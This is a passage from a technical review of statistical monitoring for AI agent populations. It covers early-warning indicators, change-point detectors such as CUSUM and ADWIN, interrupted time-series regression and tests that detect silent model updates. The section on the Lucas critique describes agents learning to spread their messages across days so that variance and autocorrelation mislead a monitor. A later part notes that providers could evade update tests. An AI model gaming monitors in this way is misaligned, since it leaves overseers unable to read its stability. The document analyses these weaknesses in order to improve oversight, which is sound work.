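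Traits shift before abundance declines only under certain conditions. Baruah and colleagues simulated populations whose optimum trait value moved by 1.5 units at various speeds. When the move took fewer than 15 generations, the population always declined before the trait visibly shifted. When it took longer, the trait could shift first if genetic variation was high. But if individuals had no cue that conditions were changing, the population declined first even when change was slow. Trait warnings are therefore weakest when change is fast, which is also when a rolling window has the least time to collect data.

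Baruah and colleagues judged whether the trait or abundance shifted first by comparing their proportional changes over 20 generations, but the result depends on where the trait's scale has its zero. The trait started at 2, so a fall of 0.2 counts as 10%. If the scale's zero were ten units lower, the same fall would count as less than 2%, and the trait might no longer appear to lead. A score for an AI agent's caution or friendliness would have this problem because, unlike body size, it would have no natural zero. Baruah and colleagues also checked their results against the *Didinium* populations that Clements and Ozgul had already studied, so the two papers do not provide independent experimental evidence.

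A useful trait must also respond to the particular danger. Body size is a natural choice when food is running out, because starving cells shrink, but it may not respond to disease. Even within one population, the choice of variable matters. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of juveniles, adults and predators in which variance and autocorrelation rose only in the number of juveniles, and only when random disturbances affected the juveniles alone.

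### Traders, software agents and the Lucas critique

Traders and software agents can respond to a monitor, unlike the cells in an ecologist's AC1 chart. The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. A relation estimated from past data depends on how people behaved under the policies of the time, so it can disappear when a new policy gives them reason to behave differently. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, applied to the historical link between high inflation and low unemployment. If a government keeps inflation high to exploit that link, workers and firms come to expect it and raise wages and prices, and unemployment may not fall.

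When an operator acts on a warning signal, correct alarms can look false, as they can after evolutionary rescue. Suppose that 40 of the last 50 alarms preceded a collapse. The operator then starts to slow the agents down after each alarm, which prevents 30 of the 40 collapses that would otherwise follow the next 50 alarms. Only 10 of those 50 alarms now precede a collapse, although the indicator detects danger as well as it did before.

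Agents can also change a warning signal without changing their stability. If an operator restricts agents after days of unusually heavy traffic, the agents might learn to send half of each day's messages the next day. Suppose the original daily traffic has a variance of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) of 0.50. The delay lowers the variance to 0.75 and raises AC1 to 0.75. The lower variance would wrongly suggest greater stability, and the higher AC1 would wrongly suggest slower recovery. Data from before the restriction can't show how large this effect will be, because the agents had no reason to delay messages then.

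Researchers have tested the indicators on financial markets, where participants act strategically. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three American stock indices (the Dow Jones, S&P 500 and NASDAQ) and two European ones (the DAX and FTSE). They found no critical slowing down before major crashes over the past century, but variance rose strongly beforehand in all five markets. They suggest that growing random disturbances caused the crashes while the markets were far from any tipping point, and warn that rising variance can also produce false alarms.

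The missing rise in AC1 is weaker evidence against a tipping point in a market than it would be in a lake. If prices recovered from shocks slowly and predictably, traders could profit by betting on the recovery, and their trades would remove much of the pattern. Unpredictable prices also behave roughly like a random walk, in which each day's price is the previous day's plus a random change. The AC1 of a random walk is already close to 1, so it has little room to rise, and its value after detrending depends heavily on the bandwidth. The seven cryptocurrency crashes in *Where does the criticality live?* showed no consistent pattern either.

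### What has been measured in AI agents

The largest measurement of change within AI agents comes from Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February 2026. Many of the agents had a persona, a short description of their character and interests. The study scored how similar posts and comments were in meaning to these personas.

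Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between an agent's persona and everything it had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. The seventh-day figure includes writing from earlier days, so it understates the change. If agents wrote the same amount each day and the decline was steady, the similarity for the seventh day's writing alone would have been about 0.44.

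However, the agents moved away from personas that had never predicted much of what they wrote. When Feng and colleagues paired personas with posts and comments by randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.491. They set a threshold that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded, and just 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments exceeded it when paired with their own agent's persona.

Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. In a sample of 9,214 agents, the posts' average similarity to the agent's persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71.0% of agents drifted away from their personas. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a response to social reward, but they report no comparison with similar agents that received few upvotes. Similarity was already falling with time, so some decline would be likely after any post. Li and colleagues, by contrast,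 found that Moltbook agents barely adapted to feedback.

A site-wide fashion for token posts could also explain part of the decline. Posts that used a fixed code to create or trade tokens made up 57.2% of the dataset, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. If an agent started publishing them after its most upvoted post, its later posts would match its persona less well, whatever reward it had received.

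These measurements give a reason to doubt that an agent's output stays the same for a week, even when its name and persona do. The average could therefore drift within a seven-day window, even if the window includes only continuing agents. The measurements concern what agents wrote about, so they do not show whether recovery from disturbances slowed or a threshold moved. They do not show evolution either, because the study did not measure inheritance or selection.

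## Finding unannounced changes in a data stream

Agents can adapt and providers can update models without announcing it, so an analyst who wants to split the record at these changes has to find them in the data. The analyst divides the record into segments in which μ, λ and σ stay roughly constant, then computes the indicators separately in each. The boundary between two segments is called a change point. Offline methods look for change points in a complete record. Live monitoring requires online methods, which process each observation as it arrives and raise an alarm when they detect a change.

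### Kinds of drift and what a detector can watch

Machine learning researchers call such changes concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms. In abrupt drift, new behaviour replaces the old at once. In gradual drift, the two coexist while the new behaviour makes up a growing share of the observations. Incremental drift is a continuous change with no distinct before and after. For AI agents, an update that reaches everyone overnight is abrupt, a staged rollout is gradual, and a slow loss of stability is incremental. Drift can also recur, so models need to recognise when earlier behaviour returns.

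Detectors also differ in whether they monitor inputs, outputs or errors. In a population of agents, the inputs are the tasks and messages that agents receive, the outputs are what they write or do, and the errors are the gaps between predictions and what happened. Most detectors monitor errors, which requires true answers to check predictions against. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that such answers are costly to obtain.

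A detector that watches only inputs avoids that cost but misses some changes. Cerqueira and colleagues ranked 14 detectors on seven real datasets. When the researchers abruptly reordered the input features, a detector that watched only inputs ranked first on every dataset. When they changed the correct answers and left the inputs alone, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14. A monitor that watches only agents' inputs could likewise miss an update that makes agents respond differently to the same tasks.

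The linear recovery model predicts each observation from the previous one. Comparing the prediction with the actual observation gives the error, so no extra data is needed.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, scores each observation by how much better it fits a changed process than an unchanged one. If f₀(x) is the probability density of an observation x before the change and f₁(x) the density afterwards, the score is ℓ = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). The test keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

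new W = max(0, old W + ℓ)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Before a change, the scores are negative on average, so W keeps returning to zero. Afterwards, they are positive on average, so W climbs. The last time W was zero is an estimate of when the change happened.

Suppose the average may rise from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 1. The score for each observation x is then x − 0.5. Observations of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.8 give W values of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5. With a threshold of b = 2, the test raises an alarm at the fifth observation and places the change just after the second.

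*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a harder example, in which the average rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The change is invisible to the eye, but CUSUM with b = 2 detected it 60 observations later. With b = 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. The short delay was lucky, since a standard approximation puts the average delay at about 250 observations.

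The test requires a description of the data before and after the change. An analyst can estimate the earlier description from a baseline period but rarely knows the later one. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) shows that a wrong guess slows detection. In the simple case above, W doesn't climb on average if the true rise is less than half the size the analyst assumed. A generalized version of the test tries every size of change and keeps the best fit, but it usually has to go back over past data at each step.

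To look for slower recovery, the test can compare two forecasts. Let y′ be the previous distance from equilibrium, y the current one and s² the variance of the new shocks. If AC1 may have changed from φ₀ to φ₁, the score is

ℓ = [(y − φ₀y′)² − (y − φ₁y′)²] / (2s²)

It is positive when the forecast that assumes the new AC1 was closer to the truth.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Let γ be the mean time between false alarms and I the average score per observation after the change, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler information. Setting b = ln(γ) keeps false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. After the change, W climbs by about I per observation, so

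delay ≈ ln(γ)/I

For large γ, no method can do better in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work in statistics, describes how he established this result, and Xie and colleagues explain that it extends to many kinds of dependent data.

*Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) gives the information for a change in AC1:

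I = (φ₁ − φ₀)² / (2(1 − φ₁²))

If AC1 rises from 0.8 to 0.9, I is 0.01/0.38, or about 0.0263. With γ = 10,000, ln(γ) is 9.21 and the delay is about 350 observations, which is about two weeks of hourly data or almost a year of daily data. The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens it by only half, to about 525 observations.

The threshold ln(γ) is conservative, so false alarms would be rarer than one in 10,000. Setting the threshold by simulation could probably cut the delay roughly in half. This estimate still assumes that AC1 changes in a single step and that its values before and after the change are known.

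A shift in the average is much easier to find. The information formula in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) implies a detection delay of about 41 observations if the equilibrium moves by two standard deviations and AC1 stays at 0.8, compared with about 5 if the observations are independent. A detector is therefore more likely to catch updates that change how much agents do than updates that change how quickly they recover.

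Monitoring several communities at once speeds up detection if they all change together, as they might when a provider updates a shared model. Information from independent records adds up, so ten communities would cut the 350-observation delay to about 35.

### Bayesian run lengths

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate how long the current segment has probably lasted. They call this the run length. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them with each observation:

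1. For each run length, use only the data from that run to calculate how probable the new observation was.
2. Multiply this by the run length's old probability.
3. Move a share H of the result to run length zero, which represents a change, and the remaining 1 − H to a run one observation longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

H is the hazard, the chance of a change at any given observation. If H is 1%, segments last 100 observations on average. Suppose the current segment has almost certainly lasted a long time, and then two observations in a row are each 50 times as probable under a new segment as under the old one. The probability that a new segment began just before those two observations rises from 1% to 33% after the first and to 93% after the second.

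With a constant hazard, the probability of run length zero always equals H, whatever the data. Evidence of a change therefore appears as a growing probability of short runs, which an analyst who watched only run length zero would miss.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, share prices and the dates of coal-mining disasters. They modelled the well data as segments averaging 250 measurements, and the drops in run length closely matched abrupt changes in the average measurement. The computation grows with the length of the record, but discarding very unlikely run lengths keeps it manageable.

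The method assumes that observations within a segment are independent and that each segment's parameters are unrelated to the previous segment's. The linear recovery model could replace the assumption of independent observations, because the method needs only a probability for each new observation. The assumption of unrelated parameters is harder to reconcile with an approach to a tipping point, where each segment should be slightly less stable than the last.

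### A window that shortens itself

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data that grows while nothing changes. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users would not have to guess how fast the data change. After each new observation, ADWIN tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part at different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and drops old data until no split exceeds the threshold.

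For values between 0 and 1, the basic threshold is

√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ controls how often false alarms occur. With δ = 0.002, the averages of two halves of 500 observations each must differ by at least 0.17 for ADWIN to detect a change. With 50 observations in each half, they must differ by at least 0.49, so a short window reveals only very large changes. After an abrupt change, the error in ADWIN's average is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations since the change, according to *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021).

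ADWIN compares averages, but slower recovery can leave the average of the record unchanged. The analyst therefore has to give ADWIN a series whose average depends on the speed of recovery. One option is to multiply each forecast error, y − φ₀y′, by the previous distance, y′. The average of this product is zero while AC1 stays at φ₀, however strong the noise, and becomes positive when AC1 rises.

| Method | Main assumptions | Output | What the analyst chooses |
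|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Known behaviour before and after the change; independent data in the basic version | An alarm and a likely date | Size of change, threshold |
| Bayesian run lengths | Independent data within segments; unrelated parameters between them | A probability for each possible age of the segment | Hazard, starting beliefs about the parameters, model of the data |
| ADWIN | Independent values within a known range | An alarm and a shorter window | Sensitivity δ, series to watch |

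### Why autocorrelation causes false alarms

All three standard versions treat each observation as independent evidence. In an autocorrelated record, one large disturbance pushes many observations in the same direction, which looks like a shift in the average.

Suppose an analyst compares the averages of two neighbouring stretches of 50 observations and raises an alarm when they differ by three standard errors. If the observations are independent, this happens by chance about once in 370 comparisons. If AC1 is 0.8, the true standard error is 2.8 times what the formula for independent observations gives, and 28% of comparisons produce a false alarm. At an AC1 of 0.9, 42% do. Because AC1 rises as recovery slows, the detector splits the record more often just when the analyst needs long segments.

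Raising the threshold of a detector that ignores autocorrelation restores its false-alarm rate, but it still performs worse than a detector that models the autocorrelation. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) set both kinds of test to a 1% false-alarm rate. When autocorrelation was strong, the test that ignored it found fewer changes and dated them less accurately.

A common alternative is to subtract φ times the previous observation from each new one and look for changes in what remains. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) recommends this, but it also changes the shape of a step. If the average jumps by δ and φ is 0.8, the processed series jumps by δ for one observation and then stays only 0.2δ above its old level. *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2014) reports that this creates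 a false change point next to each true one, so its method removes segments that last only one observation.

The analyst also needs the right φ. In simulations with weak changes, *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) found that a wrong value could make the detector ineffective. Yet φ is hard to estimate before the change points are known. Gallagher and colleagues show this with the ratio of annual rainfall in New Bedford, Massachusetts, to annual rainfall in Boston. The usual estimate of AC1 was 0.547 when they ignored three change points and 0.273 when they treated their dates as known. Their own method, which does not need the dates, gave 0.255, but another method designed to handle change points gave −0.268.

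*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) chooses the change points and AC1 together, rather than fixing AC1 in advance, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. The model has one AC1 for the whole record, which suits a record in which only the average shifts. An analyst looking for slower recovery must still estimate AC1 separately in each segment afterwards.

### How long a segment must last

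Before an analyst can report on a new segment, the detector has to notice that it has begun, and the segment has to supply enough data to estimate λ. If ε is the acceptable relative error in λ, then

segment length > ln(γ)/I + 2/(ε²λ)

The second term comes from the earlier formula for the error in λ. When AC1 changes from 0.8 to 0.9, detection takes about 350 observations. The recovery time after the change is about 9.5 observations, so estimating λ with a 20% error takes 50 recovery times, or 475 observations. The segment must therefore last about 825 observations, or 87 recovery times.

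Adding the two terms is cautious, because the analyst can reuse the data collected between the change and the alarm. If the date of the change were certain, 475 observations would be enough. But the date is uncertain, and the alarm sounded because the reused observations looked unusual, so an estimate of λ based on them is likely to exaggerate the change.

A population of agents meets the requirement only if it recovers quickly enough. If changes come every 70 days, like the model releases described earlier, 87 recovery times fit between changes only if the recovery time is below about 19 hours. The limit drops to about 3.3 hours if one of a population's 30 endpoints changes every 12 days and each change affects the whole population, and to about 1.9 hours if changes are weekly, like those to Moltbook's instruction files.

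If AC1 is 0.9 and a change arrives every 200 observations, each segment between changes contains only about 21 recoveries. The typical error in λ would be 31% even if the exact dates of the changes were known. Without those dates, the next change would usually arrive before the cautious detector had flagged the last one. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay, but the extra false alarms would split the record into even shorter segments.

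### Adapting to the warning

A system approaching a tipping point usually changes gradually. A detector that adapts to every change can therefore remove the evidence of danger along with the effects of harmless updates.

Suppose AC1 rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.90 over 2,000 observations, and a monitor replaces its baseline every 200 observations. Each comparison covers a rise of only about 0.01. Detecting the first rise, from 0.80 to 0.81, would take about 63,000 observations, so the monitor would almost certainly miss the whole change. A CUSUM test with a fixed baseline of 0.80, tuned to detect a rise to 0.90, would typically raise an alarm after about 1,900 observations.

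ADWIN has a similar weakness. Suppose it monitors a score that rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over 10,000 independent observations. With δ = 0.002, the window would stop growing at about 4,300 observations, because a longer one would exceed the threshold, so it would contain less than half of the rise. ADWIN reports each cut, but an operator who treated each report as the start of a new baseline would keep comparing the present with an already weakened population.

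Segmentation after the fact can also hide a trend. A method that assumes constant behaviour within segments will turn a slow decline in λ into a series of steps. Inside each segment, AC1 may look flat, and Kendall's τ may be close to zero. The decline then shows up across segments, so the analyst should keep the estimate of λ from every segment and compare the latest with both the earliest and the previous one.

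A permanent baseline has the opposite problem, because any lasting change, including a harmless update, will keep setting off alarms. The data alone don't determine which baseline is right. An independent record of when updates happened would help separate sudden changes that coincide with an update from a decline that continues between updates.

Two studies that combine change points with stability indicators use the indicators to find the change. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) computed AC1 and the standard deviation for learners who stopped doing mathematics practice and homework. For selected learners, it then split the record at the warning and tested whether average activity differed between the two parts. The test assumes independent observations and a split chosen in advance, so its p-values probably overstate the evidence. *Early warning indicators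 via latent stochastic dynamical systems* (2023) compares a measure of the system's dynamics in successive windows, to help doctors tell the period before an epileptic seizure from the seizure itself. Neither approach shows how to remove harmless changes first while preserving a slow warning.

### Benchmarks on gradual drift

Recent benchmarks show that detectors have difficulty even with gradual drift between two fixed patterns. Cerqueira and colleagues inserted artificial changes into real datasets at random points and repeated each test 50 times. Most detectors, including the two most consistent, SEED and STEPD, scored lower on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. Tuning each detector on the other datasets improved most of them, but not SEED.

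Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared 10 detectors on 16 datasets and also found gradual drift harder to detect. They show how much the results depend on the model whose errors the detector monitors. The table gives their results for one artificial dataset with gradual drift, using two classifiers. DDM is a detector that reacts to a rising error rate.

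| Classifier | Detector | Mean delay (observations) | Mean time between false alarms (observations) | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 518 | 9,728 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 2,858 | 91,195 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 2,689 | 238,456 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 603 | 6,846 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 975 | 70,801 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 711 | 1,408 | 40% |

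With both classifiers, ADWIN detected drifts faster than CUSUM and missed fewer of them, but it raised false alarms about ten times as often. Changing the classifier made DDM's false alarms about 170 times as frequent. The delays include only the drifts that each detector found, so they understate how long an operator might be unaware of a change.

These benchmarks are too lenient for segmentation in two ways. Iovine and colleagues do not penalize repeated alarms for the same drift, which is reasonable if an operator can ignore the extras, but in a segmented record each extra alarm creates another cut. They also treat detection as one-sided, because only a rise in errors requires action. An update that makes a population more stable still changes its baseline, so segmentation must look for changes in both directions.

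The benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues also leaves out two features of an approaching tipping point. They shuffled the observations before inserting each change to remove any existing drift, but this also removed the autocorrelation needed to detect slowing down. They did not test incremental drift, the form that a slow loss of stability would take.

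## Dating model updates from deployment logs and outside tests

A change detector has to infer the date of an update from its effects on the population. An operator that updates its own agents can record the date, and outsiders can sometimes find it by checking a provider's changelog or testing the model directly.

### What a known date saves

An analyst who knows the date of a model update needs less data to detect a shift than one who has to search for the date. Suppose a shift in the average could have happened on any of 200 dates. To keep the chance of a false finding at 5% across all of them, the simplest correction requires a shift of 3.7 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for a single date fixed in advance. Detecting the same shift equally reliably would take about 2.6 times as much data. This correction is too strict, because tests at neighbouring dates give nearly the same result,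 but searching always raises the threshold somewhat.

There is also no detection delay, so a segment in the earlier example, where AC1 rose from 0.8 to 0.9, needs only 50 recovery times instead of 87. If updates come every 70 days, the longest recovery time an analyst can handle rises from about 19 hours to about 34. False alarms are also rarer because the analyst tests only the logged dates. Five updates a year, each tested at the 5% level, produce one false finding every four years on average.

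### Interrupted time series regression

Public health researchers often know when a policy began but could not assign people to it at random. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" approach in that situation. It fits one straight line before the date and another after it:

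Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Xₜ + uₜ

Yₜ is the measured quantity at time t, and T₀ is the date of the change. Xₜ is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the original slope, β₂ the sudden change in level and β₃ the change in slope. The error, uₜ, is the difference between the measured value and the fitted line. Extending the first line past T₀ gives an estimate of what would have happened without the change.

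Suppose a population sends 1,000 messages an hour, and that rate rises by 0.1 each hour. After 500 hours, an update immediately raises the rate by 60 and halves its slope, so β₂ is 60 and β₃ is −0.05. The rate jumps from 1,050 to 1,110 and reaches 1,135 after another 500 hours. Without the update it would have reached 1,100, so the effect has shrunk from 60 messages an hour to 35.

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) is a tutorial on the method. In 2020, Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected its equation to the form above because the original could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. If β₃ multiplied t instead of t − T₀, β₂ would be 85 in the example, which is the gap between the two lines extended back to hour zero.

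The errors are usually autocorrelated, so the model needs a second equation:

uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here eₜ is a new, independent shock. As with the change detectors, ignoring the autocorrelation makes chance differences look significant. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) compares six ways of handling this on 190 published series.

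Lopez Bernal and colleagues also say that it is essential to decide in advance what form the effect should take, and that this is often omitted. An analyst who tries a step, then a slope, then a delayed step until one fits is again searching the data for an effect.

### Letting recovery change at the update

The standard model has a single φ, so it can't show whether an update slowed recovery. An analyst can let φ change at the same date:

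uₜ = (φ + κXₜ)uₜ₋₁ + eₜ

κ is the change in AC1. The recovery rate λ is −ln(φ)/Δt before the update and −ln(φ + κ)/Δt after it. The variance of eₜ also needs a separate value on each side, because an update can change the strength of the noise.

The standard error of an AC1 estimated from n observations is about √((1 − φ²)/n). Suppose AC1 is 0.80 in the 500 hours before the update and 0.90 in the 500 hours after. The two standard errors are 0.027 and 0.019, which combine to 0.033 for the difference. The estimated κ of 0.10 is three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. λ has fallen from 0.22 to 0.11 per hour, and the recovery time has grown from 4.5 to 9.5 hours.

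Without κ, the analyst would find the 60 extra messages but miss the slower recovery. The model also needs β₂, because an unmodeled step would raise AC1 and look like slower recovery. Fitting a slope as well as an average increases the upward bias in λ from about 4/T to 6/T; the latter is 0.012 per hour in a 500-hour segment. The bias is similar on both sides of the step, so most of it cancels in the comparison.

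### Staged rollouts

Operators often move traffic to a new version gradually. The analyst can then replace the step with wₜ, the share of traffic on the new version at time t:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂wₜ + uₜ

If β₂ is 60 and the rollout goes through stages of 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, the expected increases are 6, 15, 30 and 60 messages an hour. Modeling the update as a single step at the start of the rollout would underestimate the effect. For example, if exposure rises evenly over ten days and the record ends ten days later, average exposure after the start is 75%, so the estimated effect would be about 45 messages an hour rather than 60.

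Medical researchers use measured exposure in a similar way. *Assessing the impact of prescribed medicines on health outcomes* describes regressions that relate a population's health to how much of a medicine it uses. The strongest can show a dose-response relationship, in which the outcome changes with the amount used. A rollback provides another check, because the update's effect should disappear as wₜ returns to zero.

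AC1 doesn't always change in proportion to the traffic share. Suppose the two versions have AC1 values of 0.80 and 0.90, their agents don't influence one another and their shocks are equally strong. Halfway through the rollout, the total's AC1 is about 0.87 rather than the midpoint of 0.85, because the slower agents, whose AC1 is 0.90, contribute more of the variance.

When agents do influence one another, a staged rollout could reveal a threshold before the population reaches it. In the earlier example of cautious and imitative agents, the AC1 of the population average is 0.50 + 0.70w, where w is the imitators' share. Stages of 10%, 25% and 50% would give values of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.85. A line through these values reaches 1 at a 71% share, so the operator would know to stop before then. But estimating λ with a 20% error takes 50 recovery times, so if each stage lasts two days, the population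 must recover from disturbances in less than an hour.

### What defeats the regression

In the regression, any change at T₀ counts as an effect of the update, even if it came from a holiday or new instructions that began the same day. As with the earlier checks, separating these effects requires a comparison group that did not receive the update.

When a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, users may rush to finish jobs on the old version or hold work back for the new one. The days before the update are then not a reliable baseline for normal activity. The analyst can exclude those days, but has to judge how early users began to react.

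Users can also change the exposure. If they move their hardest tasks to the new version because it handles them better, wₜ depends partly on the work being done. Using the operator's planned schedule instead of the measured share avoids part of this problem. It doesn't help if dissatisfied users leave altogether, because the user population then differs before and after the update.

Frequent updates leave too little data in each segment. An 80% chance of detecting the rise in AC1 from 0.80 to 0.90 requires about 430 observations on each side of an update, or 18 days of hourly data. Weekly updates leave only 168 hourly observations per segment. An analyst could combine several updates by assuming they all had the same effect, but would rarely have reason to expect that.

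### When the log is missing or incomplete

Changelogs record launches more reliably than changes in behaviour. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the public documentation of nine model providers. Eight kept a changelog, but at most four documented how the behaviour of individual versions had changed. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of which version each alias (a general model name) currently pointed to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months.

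Some changes don't appear in any public record. None of the nine providers disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request, and none of the seven that also ran a chatbot named the dated model version behind it. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined 13 model developers and hosts and similarly found that no outsider could use public documentation to fully trace a published safety evaluation to the system in use.

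*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates two cases that a log should distinguish. In version drift, the provider changes how it delivers the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the identifier. The date of a change can also depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, as Abraham and Bucknall note. The log for a population that used both services would therefore need both dates.

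An incomplete log is still useful as prior information. Climate scientists often have incomplete logs for weather stations, whose records jump when someone moves the station or replaces an instrument. In *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015) search every month but treat documented months as more likely change points. Their default settings give a documented month a 1 in 48 prior chance of a shift and any other month a 1 in 240 chance. The search can still reject a logged date or add a missing one if the data support it. Using a log this way can help detect shifts and date them more accurately.

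The difference in the likelihood of a shift between logged and unlogged dates could be much larger for AI agents. If half of all logged updates move the average and unlogged changes move it about once every 100 days, a shift is about 50 times as likely on a day with a logged update as on any other day. However, the method assumes that AC1 is constant over the whole record, so it can date only shifts in the average.

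### Tracking the probabilities of one token

If no log exists, an outsider can test the model itself. The log-probability method that Chauvin and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request alongside a changing set of others, so the method compares averages:

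S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in sample 1 − mean log probability in sample 2|

If three tokens have means of −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 in one sample and −0.7, −1.5 and −2.4 in the next, S is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. To check whether 0.3 is unusually large, the test repeatedly shuffles the responses from both samples into two random groups and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least 0.3.

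Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models and compared their method with two others, one that uses 100 algebra questions and one that compares longer passages of output. In the table, AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The third column gives the smallest share of a model's weights whose removal each method detected with an AUC of at least 0.9.

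| Method | Overall AUC | Smallest removal detected | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | 6% | $332 |
| Comparing output text | 0.67 | 50% | $146 |

The single training step that this test can detect, mentioned earlier, was fine-tuning on one example. Changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less than full fine-tuning does, were harder for every method to detect. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

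For the 189 live endpoints described earlier, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. S should peak once the newer window contains only responses from after the change. The method can therefore date a large change to within hours, about a day after it happens. This is much faster than detecting the change from the population's own recovery rate.

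Nobody confirmed the 37 changes found this way. Two providers did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Thirty-four of the 37 changes were in models with publicly available weights. The test found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. A provider could evade the test by recognising the queries, or block it by refusing requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

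### Prompts with nearly tied answers

Most services don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al.) introduces B3IT, which needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model normally returns the same first token every time, but when tokens are nearly tied, small numerical differences between requests can change which one it returns. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token is returned every time.

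The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that give more than one first token.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears.
3. Later, send each prompt three more times and compare the answers with the record.

The simplest test reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets. In practice, B3IT uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies, averaged over the prompts. If a prompt originally gave each of two answers half the time and now gives the same answer all three times, its distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would give the same answer all three times by chance a quarter of the time, but it would do so for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests.

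In tests on altered copies of nine open models, B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Its overall AUC was 0.90, and hourly tests would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best alternative that used only output text had an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year. A search of 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, found suitable prompts for 78% of the endpoints. These prompts rarely work on a different model, so the analyst must search again after a replacement.

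In a separate trial, the researchers tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints changed under this rule. One changed because the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to the much newer Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January, according to its changelog. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

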